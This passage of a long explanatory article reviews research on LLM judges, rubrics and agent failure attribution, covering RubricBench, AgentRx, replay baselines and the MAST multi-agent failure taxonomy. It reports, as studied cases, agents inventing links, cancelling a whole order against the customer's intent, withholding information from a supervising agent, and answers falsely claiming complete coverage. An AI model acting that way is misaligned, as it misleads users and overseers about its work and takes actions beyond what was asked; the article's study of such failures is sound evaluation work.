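50% + *Q* − *L* = 43.7%

This gives an *L* of 13.3 percentage points and a *Q* of 7.0, so about two-thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. With answers of equal length, the attorneys would have chosen the excellent one about 57% of the time, which is close to the rubrics' 54.2%. That comparison is rough because nobody scored the new answers with the rubrics, and the 95% confidence interval for *Q* runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points. Part of the length effect may be legitimate, since a longer legal answer can contain more useful analysis.

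Eight LLM judges also recovered the intended order better when they compared pairs than when they scored with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the higher level in 89.0% of direct comparisons, but in only 46.5% when it scored with rubrics. The researchers didn't repeat the length test with these judges, so a preference for longer answers could explain part of this gap too.

### Objections from a review of legal grading

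Nagl's October 2026 review, *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, raises three objections to this comparison. First, prompting created the quality levels. Second, all six qualities moved together, whereas real answers differ in which legal issues they cover, which is the kind of difference rubrics are designed to detect. Third, nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers, so the result may reflect these rubrics more than rubrics in general.

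Yang and colleagues tested the objection about qualities moving together by generating answers with mixed profiles, such as strong analysis with weak precision. On 1,500 pairs, GPT-5.4 favoured the answer with the better average profile 58% of the time in direct comparisons and 45% of the time with rubrics. So the advantage of direct comparison didn't depend on all six qualities moving together, at least for this judge. But the answers still came from prompts, and no attorneys judged them.

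The objection about the rubrics is harder to answer. Pooling more attorneys' scores reduces random errors, but the scores still won't reflect qualities that the criteria leave out. Better rubrics might have narrowed the gap, and other researchers can test this because the answers and preferences are public.

Nagl also describes a study by Cope and colleagues in which GPT-5 graded 205 student scripts from four American law exams. Its scores correlated with the professors' grades at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it didn't. With the rubric, comparing scripts in pairs worked no better than scoring them one at a time. The test may favour rubrics, though, because the professors presumably graded with the same criteria in mind.

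An LLM judge can miss a decisive error even with a good rubric. In a Polish study that Nagl reviews, the judge had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis for an exam in public procurement law. It gave three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given the same three between 8 and 37 points and failed them all for fundamental errors.

### RubricBench: pairs in which the worse answer looks better

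RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs of answers on general chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. Zhang and colleagues took them from existing collections of human preferences and kept the hard ones. In some pairs, the worse answer is better formatted, more confident or at least 1.5 times as long as the better one. In others, the request has several requirements, some of them unstated, or the reasoning contains errors that the final answer doesn't reveal.

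Two people independently wrote a rubric for each request, and a senior reviewer merged them. Most of the resulting rubrics have four to six yes/no criteria. The writers saw only the request, which prevented them from fitting the criteria to the preferred answer. (Husain and Shankar advise teams to read outputs first, but those teams are looking for failures rather than building a test of judges.)

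Each judge then chose between the two answers under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the request, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often each judge matched the human preference, for five of the seven judges.

| Judge | Human rubric | Its own rubric | Gap between the two, in points | No rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.9% | 57.8% | 27.1 | 38.8% |
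| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2% | 59.3% | 24.9 | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9% | 54.6% | 28.3 | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 60.4% | 22.1 | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.4% | 46.7% | 26.7 | 40.2% |

The "27% accuracy gap" that Zhang and colleagues report is a gap of 27 percentage points. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 57.8% to 84.9%, a relative gain of 47%, and its share of wrong choices fell from 42.2% to 15.1%.

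The gap depends on which pairs are used. Guessing would be right half the time, so judges that scored about 40% without a rubric were following features that pointed to the wrong answer. A human rubric would help less on ordinary pairs, where the better answer often looks better too.

A smaller test supports the conclusion that the rubrics were at fault, not only the judges. Two people judged 100 of the pairs and were right 92% of the time with human rubrics, but only 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini scored 83% and 54%. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well people did without a rubric, so it isn't clear how much the human rubrics raised their accuracy or how much Gemini's rubrics lowered it.

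### What the model-written rubrics left out

Model-written rubrics often missed requirements that the user hadn't stated. One user wanted Java code to convert SQL database queries to MongoDB's format, covering "all the cases". The human rubric required the answer to state that full coverage isn't realistic and to define which cases it covers. The model's rubric required particular programming tools and treated full coverage as achievable, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything over one that stated its limits.

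Another user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but did not give an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's rewarded a correct calculation from an assumed rate. The consequences were worst for safety. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote its own rubrics using one method, it judged 25.3% of the safety pairs correctly, compared with 91.3% using human rubrics, because its criteria often did not require a refusal.

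Across five methods, the model-written rubrics missed 46% to 74% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the model-written criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too strong, because a short human rubric can leave out a sensible criterion. A language model did the matching, and people agreed with it on 79% of a sample.

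More computation didn't close the gap. When GPT-4o mini sampled 32 rubrics per request instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. Two rounds of revision left Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy almost unchanged, at 58.2%. But two randomly chosen human criteria raised Gemini's accuracy to 75.4%, and eight raised it to 85.3%. Extra samples rarely supplied the missing requirement because they mostly repeated what the model had already generated.

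Some errors remained even with human rubrics. One criterion required complete code that the user could paste in. The judge marked an answer as failing this requirement but still chose it because it explained the problem better. In another pair, both answers met every criterion, so the judge added another to choose between them.

### Learning criteria from preferences

By June 2026 another group had nearly closed the gap on RubricBench with a different approach. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, argue that models fail because they describe what a good answer looks like, when the judge needs criteria that separate two similar answers. Their method learns about 1,000 reusable criteria from 36,591 pairs of answers with known preferences:

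1. A language model reads a preferred and a rejected answer and proposes criteria that tell them apart.
2. Software learns how much weight each criterion deserves and which criteria suit which requests.
3. The method finds the pairs that it still ranks wrongly or only narrowly right, and generates new answers that are almost as good as the preferred ones.
4. The language model proposes criteria for these hard cases, and the software removes those that are duplicates or contribute little.

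For a new request, the software selects six criteria without looking at the answers. The judge marks each answer as passing or failing each criterion, and also says which answer is better on it. That second verdict counts a quarter as much as a difference between pass and fail, so two answers that both pass can still receive different scores. The total is

score = sum of (relevance to the request × learned weight × verdict)

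With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the method reached 82.8% accuracy on RubricBench. The same judge scored 59.0% with its own rubrics and 83.1% with human ones, so the method narrowed the gap to human rubrics from 24.1 points to 0.3. Giving the six criteria equal weights reduced accuracy to 64.3%. The criteria also worked with four other judges, which scored between 77.4% and 82.4%.

The method needs many human preferences, though it doesn't need people to write rubrics. Its training pairs came from HelpSteer3, one of the collections used to build RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed the 4.86% of examples that shared long runs of words with their test sets. The remaining examples could still reflect the same annotators' tastes, which would make the method perform better on RubricBench than on a new product.

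Learned and human rubrics with similar accuracy can also detect different faults. The two led to different results on 26.8% of the pairs, and each was right on about half of those. The learned criteria did worse on safety, at 83.8% against 92.5%. In one case, a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, and the learned criteria led to a tidy list of suggestions being preferred over the revised statement. None of the criteria covered whether the answer had done the task.

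### When a rubric makes a judge worse

Sun and colleagues also tested judges on three broader sets of answer pairs. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without a rubric, 78.5% with rubrics it wrote itself, and 87.2% with the learned criteria. On these pairs, the judge already chose well on overall impression, and following mediocre criteria made its choices worse.

A task-specific rubric can also reduce a judge's accuracy. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested judges on documents that averaged more than 9,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A rubric raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 59% to 72% on one set of research reports, but lowered it from 78% to 61% when the model ranked scientific surveys by their content. GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.1 showed the same pattern.

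On a third task, checking whether a long chain of reasoning reached the right answer, a reference answer raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 60% to 89%, while a rubric lowered it to 56%. A team should therefore compare its judge's accuracy with and without the rubric on labelled outputs.

### General criteria and criteria for one request

General criteria take less work because a team can write them once, but they may not distinguish between answers. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) tested this on medical conversations from HealthBench under four conditions: no rubric, five general criteria such as accuracy and completeness, 37 more specific criteria shared by many conversations, and the physicians' criteria for each conversation. Several small Qwen models had to score a physician's answer above a bad one.

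Judges were consistently most accurate with criteria written for each conversation. They were also more accurate with the 37 shared criteria than with no rubric. They often marked both answers as meeting the broader criteria, which produced many ties.

However, the way Dhole made the bad answers favours specific criteria. A model wrote each one by following rubrics from other, randomly chosen conversations. Such an answer will probably fail criteria about the patient's actual problem, even if it is clear and otherwise accurate. The test shows that specific criteria catch irrelevant answers, but a subtle medical error would be harder to catch.

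Dhole also had a model write criteria for each conversation. In one conversation, a woman in labour at a small rural health post asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric rewards specific advice, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first, and deducts 10 points for suggesting manoeuvres she can't perform on herself. The model's rubric has vaguer criteria, such as giving clear steps for arranging transport.

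The model's rubric also has a serious scoring error, because all five of its penalties describe good behaviour. For example, a reply loses 5 points for avoiding advice to manage complications at home. The five penalties total 17 points, as do the five rewards, so a reply that met all ten criteria would score (17 − 17) / 17 = 0. Errors like this may help explain why the model's rubrics gave an average score of −0.035 over 300 conversations, while the physicians' rubrics gave 0.366.

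RubricRAG improves the criteria by finding 20 similar conversations and showing the model the rubrics physicians wrote for them, so it still depends on human-written rubrics. This raised the rank correlation between scores under the model's rubrics and scores under the physicians' rubrics from 0.43 to 0.55. It also brought the average score to 0.408, although the model's rubrics contained more near-duplicates.

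### Ranking answers and finding faults

The attorneys' answers differed slightly in many qualities. An overall comparison can reflect all of these differences, while a criterion about one required point often gives the same result for both answers. In many RubricBench pairs, the worse answer looks more impressive but misses one important requirement. A criterion that states the requirement directs the judge to it.

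Yang and colleagues tested scoring answers with a rubric against comparing them in pairs without one, while Zhang and colleagues used pairs throughout and changed only the rubric. A team choosing between two versions of an assistant can combine the methods by comparing answers in pairs and giving the judge the requirements that matter most. Yang and colleagues suggest something similar, but their attorneys never compared pairs using a rubric.

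Ranking is of little use for monitoring, because the better reply in a pair can still contain the fault. If every reply from the shop's assistant began to wrongly promise a refund in two days, comparing today's replies with last month's might reveal a decline, but the preferences alone wouldn't show that this promise had caused it. A yes/no criterion for the wrong refund period would show the failure rate rising to 100%.

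The ties that made the legal rubrics poor at ranking needn't be a problem for monitoring. If two answers both identify the relevant clause, the criterion should give them the same verdict. That verdict has to be correct, but it doesn't have to help decide which answer is better.

A team can also use criteria written for individual requests for monitoring if it assigns each one to a shared failure category. "Gives five working days for the refund" and "gives 30 days for returns" could both belong to "wrong policy detail". The judge checks the specific fact, and software counts the failures across all requests. Without shared categories, the team would have no failure rate to track, because each of its thousands of criteria would apply to only one conversation.

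Neither JudgmentBench nor RubricBench measures how often a judge's verdict on a single criterion is correct. Nagl reports more direct evidence from a legal research test with yes/no criteria written by attorneys. LLM judges from three companies agreed with the majority verdict of three attorneys at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, while individual attorneys agreed with one another at 0.64. The comparison favors the LLM judges, because a majority verdict varies less than one attorney's, but it suggests that they can apply well-written legal criteria about as consistently as attorneys do.

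## AgentRx: finding the step where an agent's run failed

A yes/no verdict on the finished output is enough for a short reply to a customer. But an agent may take 50 steps to produce its output, and a verdict on the result doesn't show which of them went wrong. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* criticizes the usual measure, whether the agent finished its task, for this reason. The article announces AgentRx, a Microsoft Research tool that analyzes the trace of a failed run and identifies both the step and the kind of failure. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and the failed runs used to test it.

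### Two failed runs

The error people notice can come many steps after its cause. One of the failed runs comes from Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an agent called the Orchestrator gives work to other agents that browse the web, read files or write code. The task required arrival times for a particular date. People who read the trace marked 22 failures.

| Step | What went wrong |
|---|---|
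| 5 | WebSurfer, the browsing agent, returns without the arrival times |
| 13 to 60 | WebSurfer fails nine more times to find information for that date |
| 66 | The Orchestrator decides to ask for the information by email |
| 70 to 116 | The Orchestrator goes back to the email plan ten times |
| 120 | The Orchestrator tries email or phone |

The annotators put the cause at step 5, 115 steps before the last failure they marked. Someone who read only the end of this trace would see an agent trying to send emails and might add an instruction against it, but the agent would still have no arrival times.

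The first error isn't always the cause, though. In another Magentic-One run, the agents needed data from a research paper. WebSurfer had trouble opening the documents early on, and at step 17 it failed to download and search the PDF. The Orchestrator then switched to FileSurfer, an agent that handles files, which downloaded the paper. But at step 33 FileSurfer tried to open a file at an invented address, and the run never recovered. Who&When, an older dataset of failed runs, labels step 3 as the mistake. Barke and colleagues chose step 33, because the switch to FileSurfer had resolved the earlier trouble.

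AgentRx calls this step the critical failure, meaning the first failure from which the run does not recover. It also describes the failure as "unrecoverable", which is a stronger claim. WebSurfer could still have found the arrival times at step 13, so step 5 is critical only in the sense that the run never recovered from it.

### Nine categories

Three annotators derived the categories by open coding, the method Husain used on the leasing assistant's traces. They marked every failure in a run before picking the critical one, and later applied the finished definitions to the remaining runs.

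| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction or plan not followed | The agent has the right goal and enough information, but skips, reorders or adds steps | An agent handling a cloud incident leaves out the instruction to delete a leftover virtual machine |
| Invention of new information | It relies on something no source supports, or drops relevant information | It makes up a web link |
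| Invalid invocation | A tool rejects a badly formed request | It tries to modify an order without naming a replacement item |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | It draws the wrong conclusion from what a tool or another agent returned | It miscounts the T-shirts in stock |
| Intent–plan misalignment | It pursues the wrong goal or breaks a key constraint through misunderstanding | It cancels a whole order to remove a garden hose |
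| Under-specified user intent | Information needed for the task is missing | The customer wants a black lamp, and the shop sells several |
| Intent not supported | No available tool can do what the user wants | The user wants a snapshot from a YouTube video |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy or access restriction blocks a sound plan | A website demands proof that the visitor is human |
| System failure | A tool or connection is down | The agent can't reach a database |

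Each run gets one category, based on its critical failure. A checklist of yes/no questions settles close cases. A failed tool call counts as an invalid invocation only if the tool reports a malformed request. A timeout counts as a system failure, and a login page counts as a guardrail.

Three people independently labelled 30 runs, with an average kappa of 0.89, which is very high for this kind of work. Barke and colleagues don't separately report how often the annotators chose the same step. The arrival-time run suggests that the step could be harder to agree on than the category.

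### Checking every step

AgentRx doesn't ask a judge to find the failure in the raw trace unaided. It first looks for broken rules:

1. Software converts the trace into a common format.
2. A language model writes constraints, which are rules that a correct run should satisfy. It derives some from the tool descriptions and any written policy, and others from the task and the steps so far.
3. Each constraint has a guard, which determines when the rule applies, and an assertion, which must then hold. Code checks assertions about exact values, and a language model checks those that require reading.
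4. The software logs each violation with its step number and the evidence.
5. An LLM judge reads the task, the trace, the log and the checklist, then names the critical step and its category.

In one retail run, a customer asks about T-shirts, and the assistant looks up the product and reports that 11 variants are available. The guard applies because the assistant has just mentioned T-shirts. The assertion is that the reply gives the number of variants marked as available in the latest product data. Code counts those variants, finds a different number and logs the mismatch. An engineer can compare the reply with the data without reading the rest of the trace.

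A second constraint comes from the shop's policy, which requires the customer's explicit consent before the assistant cancels or changes an order. A language model checks whether the assistant described the action, whether the customer agreed and whether the order numbers match. If the evidence is unclear, the check passes, which reduces false alarms but misses some real violations.

A violation isn't necessarily the critical failure. In the T-shirt run, the assistant also gave product information at step 3 without first confirming the customer's identity. That broke the policy, but it didn't cause the wrong count. The judge has to weigh such violations against the rest of the run, and can reject entries in the log.

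The log can also cause the judge to mistake a symptom for the cause of a failure. In one Magentic-One run, the Orchestrator wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and planned around it. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked a request. The violations drew the judge's attention to the block, and AgentRx labeled the failure "guardrails triggered" instead of "invention of new information", so an engineer who trusted the diagnosis would have tried to fix the wrong problem.

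### Results on 170 failed runs

The first version of the benchmark had 115 failed runs. The latest has 170, from 11 settings, which annotators spent 62.5 hours labelling. It includes retail conversations from τ-bench, a test in which a language model plays the customer, and runs of Flash, a Microsoft agent that follows troubleshooting guides for cloud services. The newest 45 runs come from Who&When and from MAST, a collection of failures by teams of agents. The categories were fixed before annotators labelled these 45 runs, which tests whether they work on other systems.

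In the baseline, GPT-5 judges each run from the trace and the category definitions, without a violation log or checklist. The table compares this baseline with AgentRx using both the log and the checklist, with constraints written step by step. Accuracy is the share of runs in which the judge matched the annotators exactly.

| Runs | Median steps | Step: judge alone | Step: AgentRx | Category: judge alone | Category: AgentRx |
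|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail (39) | 36 | 29.9% | 39.3% | 30.8% | 47.0% |
| Cloud incidents (42) | 3 | 80.2% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 59.5% |
| Web and files (44) | 33 | 32.6% | 35.6% | 35.6% | 42.4% |
| Who&When and MAST (45) | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 46.7% | 59.3% |

Weighted by the number of runs, AgentRx raised step accuracy from about 49% to 54% and category accuracy from 43% to 52%. These gains are useful but smaller than the paper's headline figures suggest. Its 75% improvement in finding the step is a relative gain over the Who&When method, adapted to look for the critical failure. On the retail runs, that method found 18.8% of the critical steps, and AgentRx's best variant found 42.7%. The best variant also varied between groups of runs. On the cloud incidents, it was the checklist without the violation log, so the constraints contributed nothing to that result.

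Microsoft announced a gain of 23.6 percentage points in finding the step where a run failed, measured on the original 115 runs. In the latest version, even the best variant for each group gains only 2 to 13 points over the judge alone.

A wrong answer can still save an engineer some reading if it is close to the right step. On the web and file tasks, the judge's answer was on average 22.5 steps away, and AgentRx reduced this to 12.4, which still leaves a lot of trace to search. A cheaper version of AgentRx, which writes all the constraints at once, costs 18 cents per run, compared with 5 cents for the judge alone. A person needs 20 minutes or more to find the step by hand.

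The overall accuracy doesn't show that AgentRx never correctly identified under-specified intent, the most common category in the retail runs, with 13 of the 39 failures. It's much harder to write a constraint that detects a question the assistant should have asked than one that catches a wrong number in a reply.

### Always naming the last step

Naagarajan and Streif (October 2026) showed in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that a method can score high at finding the failed step without reading the run. They tested a rule that always names the last step. On τ-bench conversations handled by Llama models, the rule was right for 96% of retail failures, and for 88% and 67% of failures in two sets of airline runs. Every other method they tested did worse on these three sets.

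The rule does well because the researchers assigned the labels using replay, which tests whether a run could still have succeeded after a given step. Software repeats the agent's actions up to that step on a fresh copy of the database, then carries out the correct remaining actions. If the database ends up in the right state, the task was still achievable.

In the garden hose example, the customer wanted to cancel only the hose, but the agent cancelled the whole order. Before that step, taking the correct actions would still have produced the right result. If the shop can't restore a cancelled order, no later actions can fix the mistake, so replay identifies the cancellation as the decisive step.

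Most of the failed runs contained no decisive step. The agent stopped early or passed the customer to a human, and the correct actions would still have worked at any point. By convention, the label for these runs is the step where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. In a larger set of 596 failures, replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66, or 11%.

On 38 failures with a confirmed step, the advantage disappeared. The best of three rules (always guess the first, middle or last step) was right 44% of the time, compared with 42.5% expected from random guessing, which was that high because the runs were short. The 44% is uncertain with so few failures, but it is no evidence that position alone reveals the cause.

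The share of confirmed steps was 87% for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks in a newer version of τ-bench and 8% for a coding agent. A looser definition of an unrecoverable state raised the coding agent's share to 52%. Because the share varies so widely, a benchmark should report it along with its accuracy figures.

### Which systems keep their advantage

Naagarajan and Streif propose subtracting the accuracy of the best position rule from a method's own accuracy. They applied this to ten published results on Who&When, where the labelled mistakes tend to fall in the first half of a run. Six were clearly better than the best position rule. Two of these were from RAFFLES, one on each part of the data set. Three were on the algorithm-generated part, from CORRECT and from AgenTracer with and without the correct answer to the task. The sixth was from CHIEF on the hand-crafted part.

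| System | Algorithm-generated runs | Hand-crafted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best position rule | 15.9% | 12.1% |
| RAFFLES | 51.6%, clear | 27.6%, clear |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% and 42.9%, both clear | 20.7%, not clear |
| CORRECT | 38.1%, clear | 17.2%, not clear |
| CHIEF | not included | 29.3%, clear |
| Best original Who&When method | 25.4%, not clear | 8.6%, below the rule |

They cite AgentRx but didn't test it. Its labels come from people looking for the critical failure, so a last-step rule would probably do worse on them than on labels that mark where the agent gave up. The paper's retail examples have critical failures at steps such as 7, 17 and 24, in a group of runs with a median of 36 steps. The cloud incidents are more of a concern because their median is three steps, so a random guess would be right about a third of the time, and always guessing the same position could do much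 better. The 80% accuracy on those runs is hard to interpret without that comparison, which anyone can make because the benchmark is public.

The correction also affects AgentScope, a later tool of the same kind from *Diagnosing with Insights*. AgentScope turns a trace into a graph and checks it against a fixed set of rules, one for each failure type. With GPT-5.1, it found 25.4% of the labelled steps in the algorithm-generated runs, slightly below the 26.0% that Naagarajan and Streif found by always naming the second step. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it found at least 36.5%.

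### What replay can and cannot test

Replay gives strong evidence about which action made success impossible, but it doesn't show why an agent gave up. Suppose an assistant misreads the returns policy at step 3 and hands the customer over to a human at step 8. Replay finds no decisive step because the correct actions would still work, but an engineer needs to know about the misreading. To test whether it caused the failure, the engineer could correct it, let the agent continue from there several times and see whether it succeeds more often.

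The AgentScope paper instead inserted faults into successful runs and kept the ones that then failed, so the cause of each failure was known in advance. On 303 such runs, without the correct answer to the task, AgentScope found the exact faulty step 30% to 35% of the time, depending on the model. The simpler judges found it at most 18% of the time. Inserted faults may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, but AgentScope's advantage here doesn't depend on annotators' opinions about what caused a failure.

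Methods disagree partly because they look for different steps. Who&When usually labels the first mistake, AgentRx the first mistake the agent doesn't recover from, and AgentScope the one that best explains the bad outcome. Many of AgentScope's "wrong" answers with GPT-5.1 were later steps in the same chain of errors. A judge's accuracy therefore also depends on whether its instructions specify which step to find. When Naagarajan and Streif told a judge that runs without a harmful action were labeled at the point where the agent gave up, its accuracy on one set of airline runs rose from 41% to 85%. The judge had been looking for an earlier cause, which may have been more useful to an engineer.

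### Searching much longer traces

By September 2026, Raj, Lee and colleagues had built a test from 50 failed runs with a median trace length of 286,000 tokens, compared with about 7,000 for the AgentRx retail runs they also used (*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, 2026). On long traces, a judge tends to settle on a plausible cause before it has read most of the evidence.

The Continual Search method lets the judge answer, then prompts it three more times to challenge that answer and look at evidence it hasn't read. A control condition only asks the judge to reconsider. The scores below are F1, which penalises both missed faults and false positives.

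| Judge | First answer | After reconsidering | After Continual Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |

Reading more evidence clearly helped Opus 4.8, while GPT-5.5 gained just as much from being told to think again. On another set of long traces, a single answer from Opus 4.8 scored 0.482, a majority vote over four separate answers scored 0.430, and Continual Search scored 0.543 at about half the cost of the vote.

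The extra prompts didn't help when tested on 29 of the AgentRx retail runs, where the judge had probably read nearly everything the first time. Opus 4.8 found the critical step in 12 runs at first and 11 after the extra prompts, and GPT-5.5 went from 9 to 7. Changes of one or two runs mean little, but newer models working alone still missed the annotated step in more than half of these short runs. Raj and colleagues didn't give them AgentRx's violation log, so it is unclear how much the constraints would help a current judge.

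### What an engineer gains

GPT-4o failed 39 (34%) of the 115 retail tasks that Barke and colleagues gave it. The failure rate doesn't show what to change, but the annotators sorted the failures into categories that likely need different fixes.

| Category | Failures | Where an engineer might start |
|---|---|---|
| Under-specified user intent | 13 | Have the agent ask, or add the missing detail to the test |
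| Instruction or plan not followed | 8 | Enforce the required step in code |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | 8 | Have the tool return the count |
| Intent–plan misalignment | 6 | State the limits of each action, such as cancelling an order |
| Intent not supported | 2 | Add a tool, or have the agent explain that it can't help |
| Invention of new information | 1 | Check the claim against the tool's data |
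| System failure | 1 | Repair the connection |

The largest group of failures may not be the agent's fault. In the black lamp case, the test instructions didn't specify which lamp the customer wanted, so the agent had no reliable way to reach the expected result. In a count of failed runs, this is still counted as the agent's failure.

The engineer can use the step to decide where to start reading and where to restart the run. Restarting just before the T-shirt count, with a tool that returns the total, would test that repair without depending on the earlier steps. The category and step don't establish which layer is responsible, since the harness may have cut part of the T-shirt list before the model saw it. Raj and colleagues therefore also assign each fault to the model, the harness, the environment or the grader. Researchers have used MAST to test whether such a diagnosis leads to better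 repairs.

To monitor an agent, a team would need these counts every week without paying people to read every failed run. A team can't yet rely on AgentRx alone for the counts, because it would have missed all 13 failures in the largest retail category. If failures in that category doubled, an alert based on AgentRx's labels might not go off. A team could use the steps AgentRx suggests to read failed runs faster, and have a person label a random sample of those runs to estimate the counts.

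## MAST: failure categories for teams of agents, and what repairs them

AgentRx tries to identify the step and category of a failure, but developers must still choose a repair, such as rewriting a prompt, changing how the agents work together, fixing a tool or running the task again. Several studies have compared such repairs using MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST for systems in which several LLM agents with different roles exchange messages to complete one task. One such system, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents acting as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester.

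### Fourteen categories in three groups

Cemri and colleagues derived the categories by reading 150 traces, using the same grounded theory method that Husain used for the leasing assistant. Annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, but on only 15 traces, and they discussed disagreements and revised the definitions as they went. Labels from an LLM annotator then matched the human labels with a kappa of 0.77. The LLM found 77% of the failures people had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported were correct. The researchers used it to label more than 1,600 traces from seven systems.

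| Group | Category | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeys the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Disobeys its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeats completed steps | 15.7% |
| | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
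| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholds information | 0.85% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Stops too early | 6.2% |
| | Checks the result partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Checks the result wrongly | 9.1% |

An example from the system design group is ChatDev's attempt at Wordle, a game with a new five-letter word each day. ChatDev wrote a program with a small, fixed word list. When the researchers explicitly asked for a version without a fixed list, ChatDev produced another fixed list and introduced new errors.

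In one example of misalignment, a supervising agent told a second agent to log in to a phone app with an email address. The second agent had read in the app's documentation that the login required a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor. The logins kept failing, and the task failed too.

One example of a failure in the verification group is a chess program written by ChatDev. It passed superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but still had bugs because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess.

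The name "system design" suggests a cause, but the categories in that group are symptoms too, so they don't show which repair to try.

### The same categories with newer models

MAST's traces come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the shares in the table may not describe current systems. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) applied the taxonomy to Google's Gemini 3 models. A cheap model, Gemini 3 Flash, carried out the tasks and could get advice from a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper compared several rules for when to ask for advice, including ARIA, which learns from earlier runs when advice is worth its cost.

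The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The last two columns give the main fault in the runs that still failed.

| When the cheap model gets advice | Bugs fixed | Verification | Ignored input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0% | 86% | – |
| At random | 28.0% | 68% | 16% |
| At fixed points, such as the start and end | 41.3% | 46% | 47% |
| When ARIA decides | 48.0% | 34% | 58% |

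Working alone, the cheap model mostly failed because it didn't check its work properly. Well-timed advice removed many of those failures, but the most common fault then became ignoring relevant advice. Ignored input also became more common in absolute terms, rising from about 17 out of 150 runs with random advice to about 45 with ARIA, while verification failures fell from 70 to 26.

Ignored input made up 17.3% of failures across all of Sowietzki and colleagues' experiments, compared with 1.9% in MAST's data. The system in these experiments was built around an adviser and so had more advice to ignore, which means the higher share doesn't show that newer models are worse at taking advice. Sowietzki and colleagues conclude that a failure profile describes the whole system, not just the models in it.

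*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which used MAST to study agents that carry out investigations, also found problems with verification. Of the categories compared, incorrect verification best separated failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, it appeared in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. Because half of that model's successful runs also had the fault, a count of the fault alone would overstate how much repairing it could help.

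### Better prompts or a new workflow

Cemri and colleagues tested both kinds of repair on ChatDev. In the first, they rewrote the agents' role prompts so that only a senior agent could end a discussion and the agents checking the work paid more attention to unusual cases. In the second, they replaced ChatDev's fixed sequence of stages with a cycle that repeats until the agent acting as chief technology officer approves the result or the process reaches a limit.

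Another test used AG2, a framework in which agents solve problems by conversation. A student agent and an assistant agent worked on school mathematics. The improved prompt was more clearly organised and had a section on checking the answer. The new workflow used three agents, one to reason, one to write code and one to check. Only the checker could end the conversation.

| System and test | Original | Better prompts | New workflow |
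|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, writing whole programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, short coding problems | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics | 84.25% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

The largest gain came from the new ChatDev workflow, but the test had only 32 programs. ChatDev got 8 right originally, 11 with better prompts and 13 with the new workflow. On mathematics with GPT-4, a better prompt raised the score by five points and a new workflow raised it by less than one. These results don't support a general preference for either repair.

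The two repairs are also hard to separate. A rule about which agent may end a discussion is part of the workflow even if it's written in a prompt. The paper's introduction describes ChatDev's gain of 9.4 points as a workflow improvement, but its results table lists it under better prompts. The new workflow also gives ChatDev more chances to correct its work, so some of its gain may come from the extra attempts.

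### Repairing a failure or getting lucky

An agent can fail a task once and complete it the next time even if nothing has changed. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate real repairs from such luck. They gave 200 web tasks to three multi-agent systems (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One), all running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed.

Their software records every model reply and tool result in a run. To test a repair, it restarts the system and replays the recording up to a chosen step, then adds a message and lets the agents continue live. Everything before that step is the same as in the failed run, so the repair can't succeed merely because the agents started differently.

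They condensed the most common MAST categories into four and wrote a repair for each.

| Category | Based on MAST's | What the repair message does |
|---|---|---|
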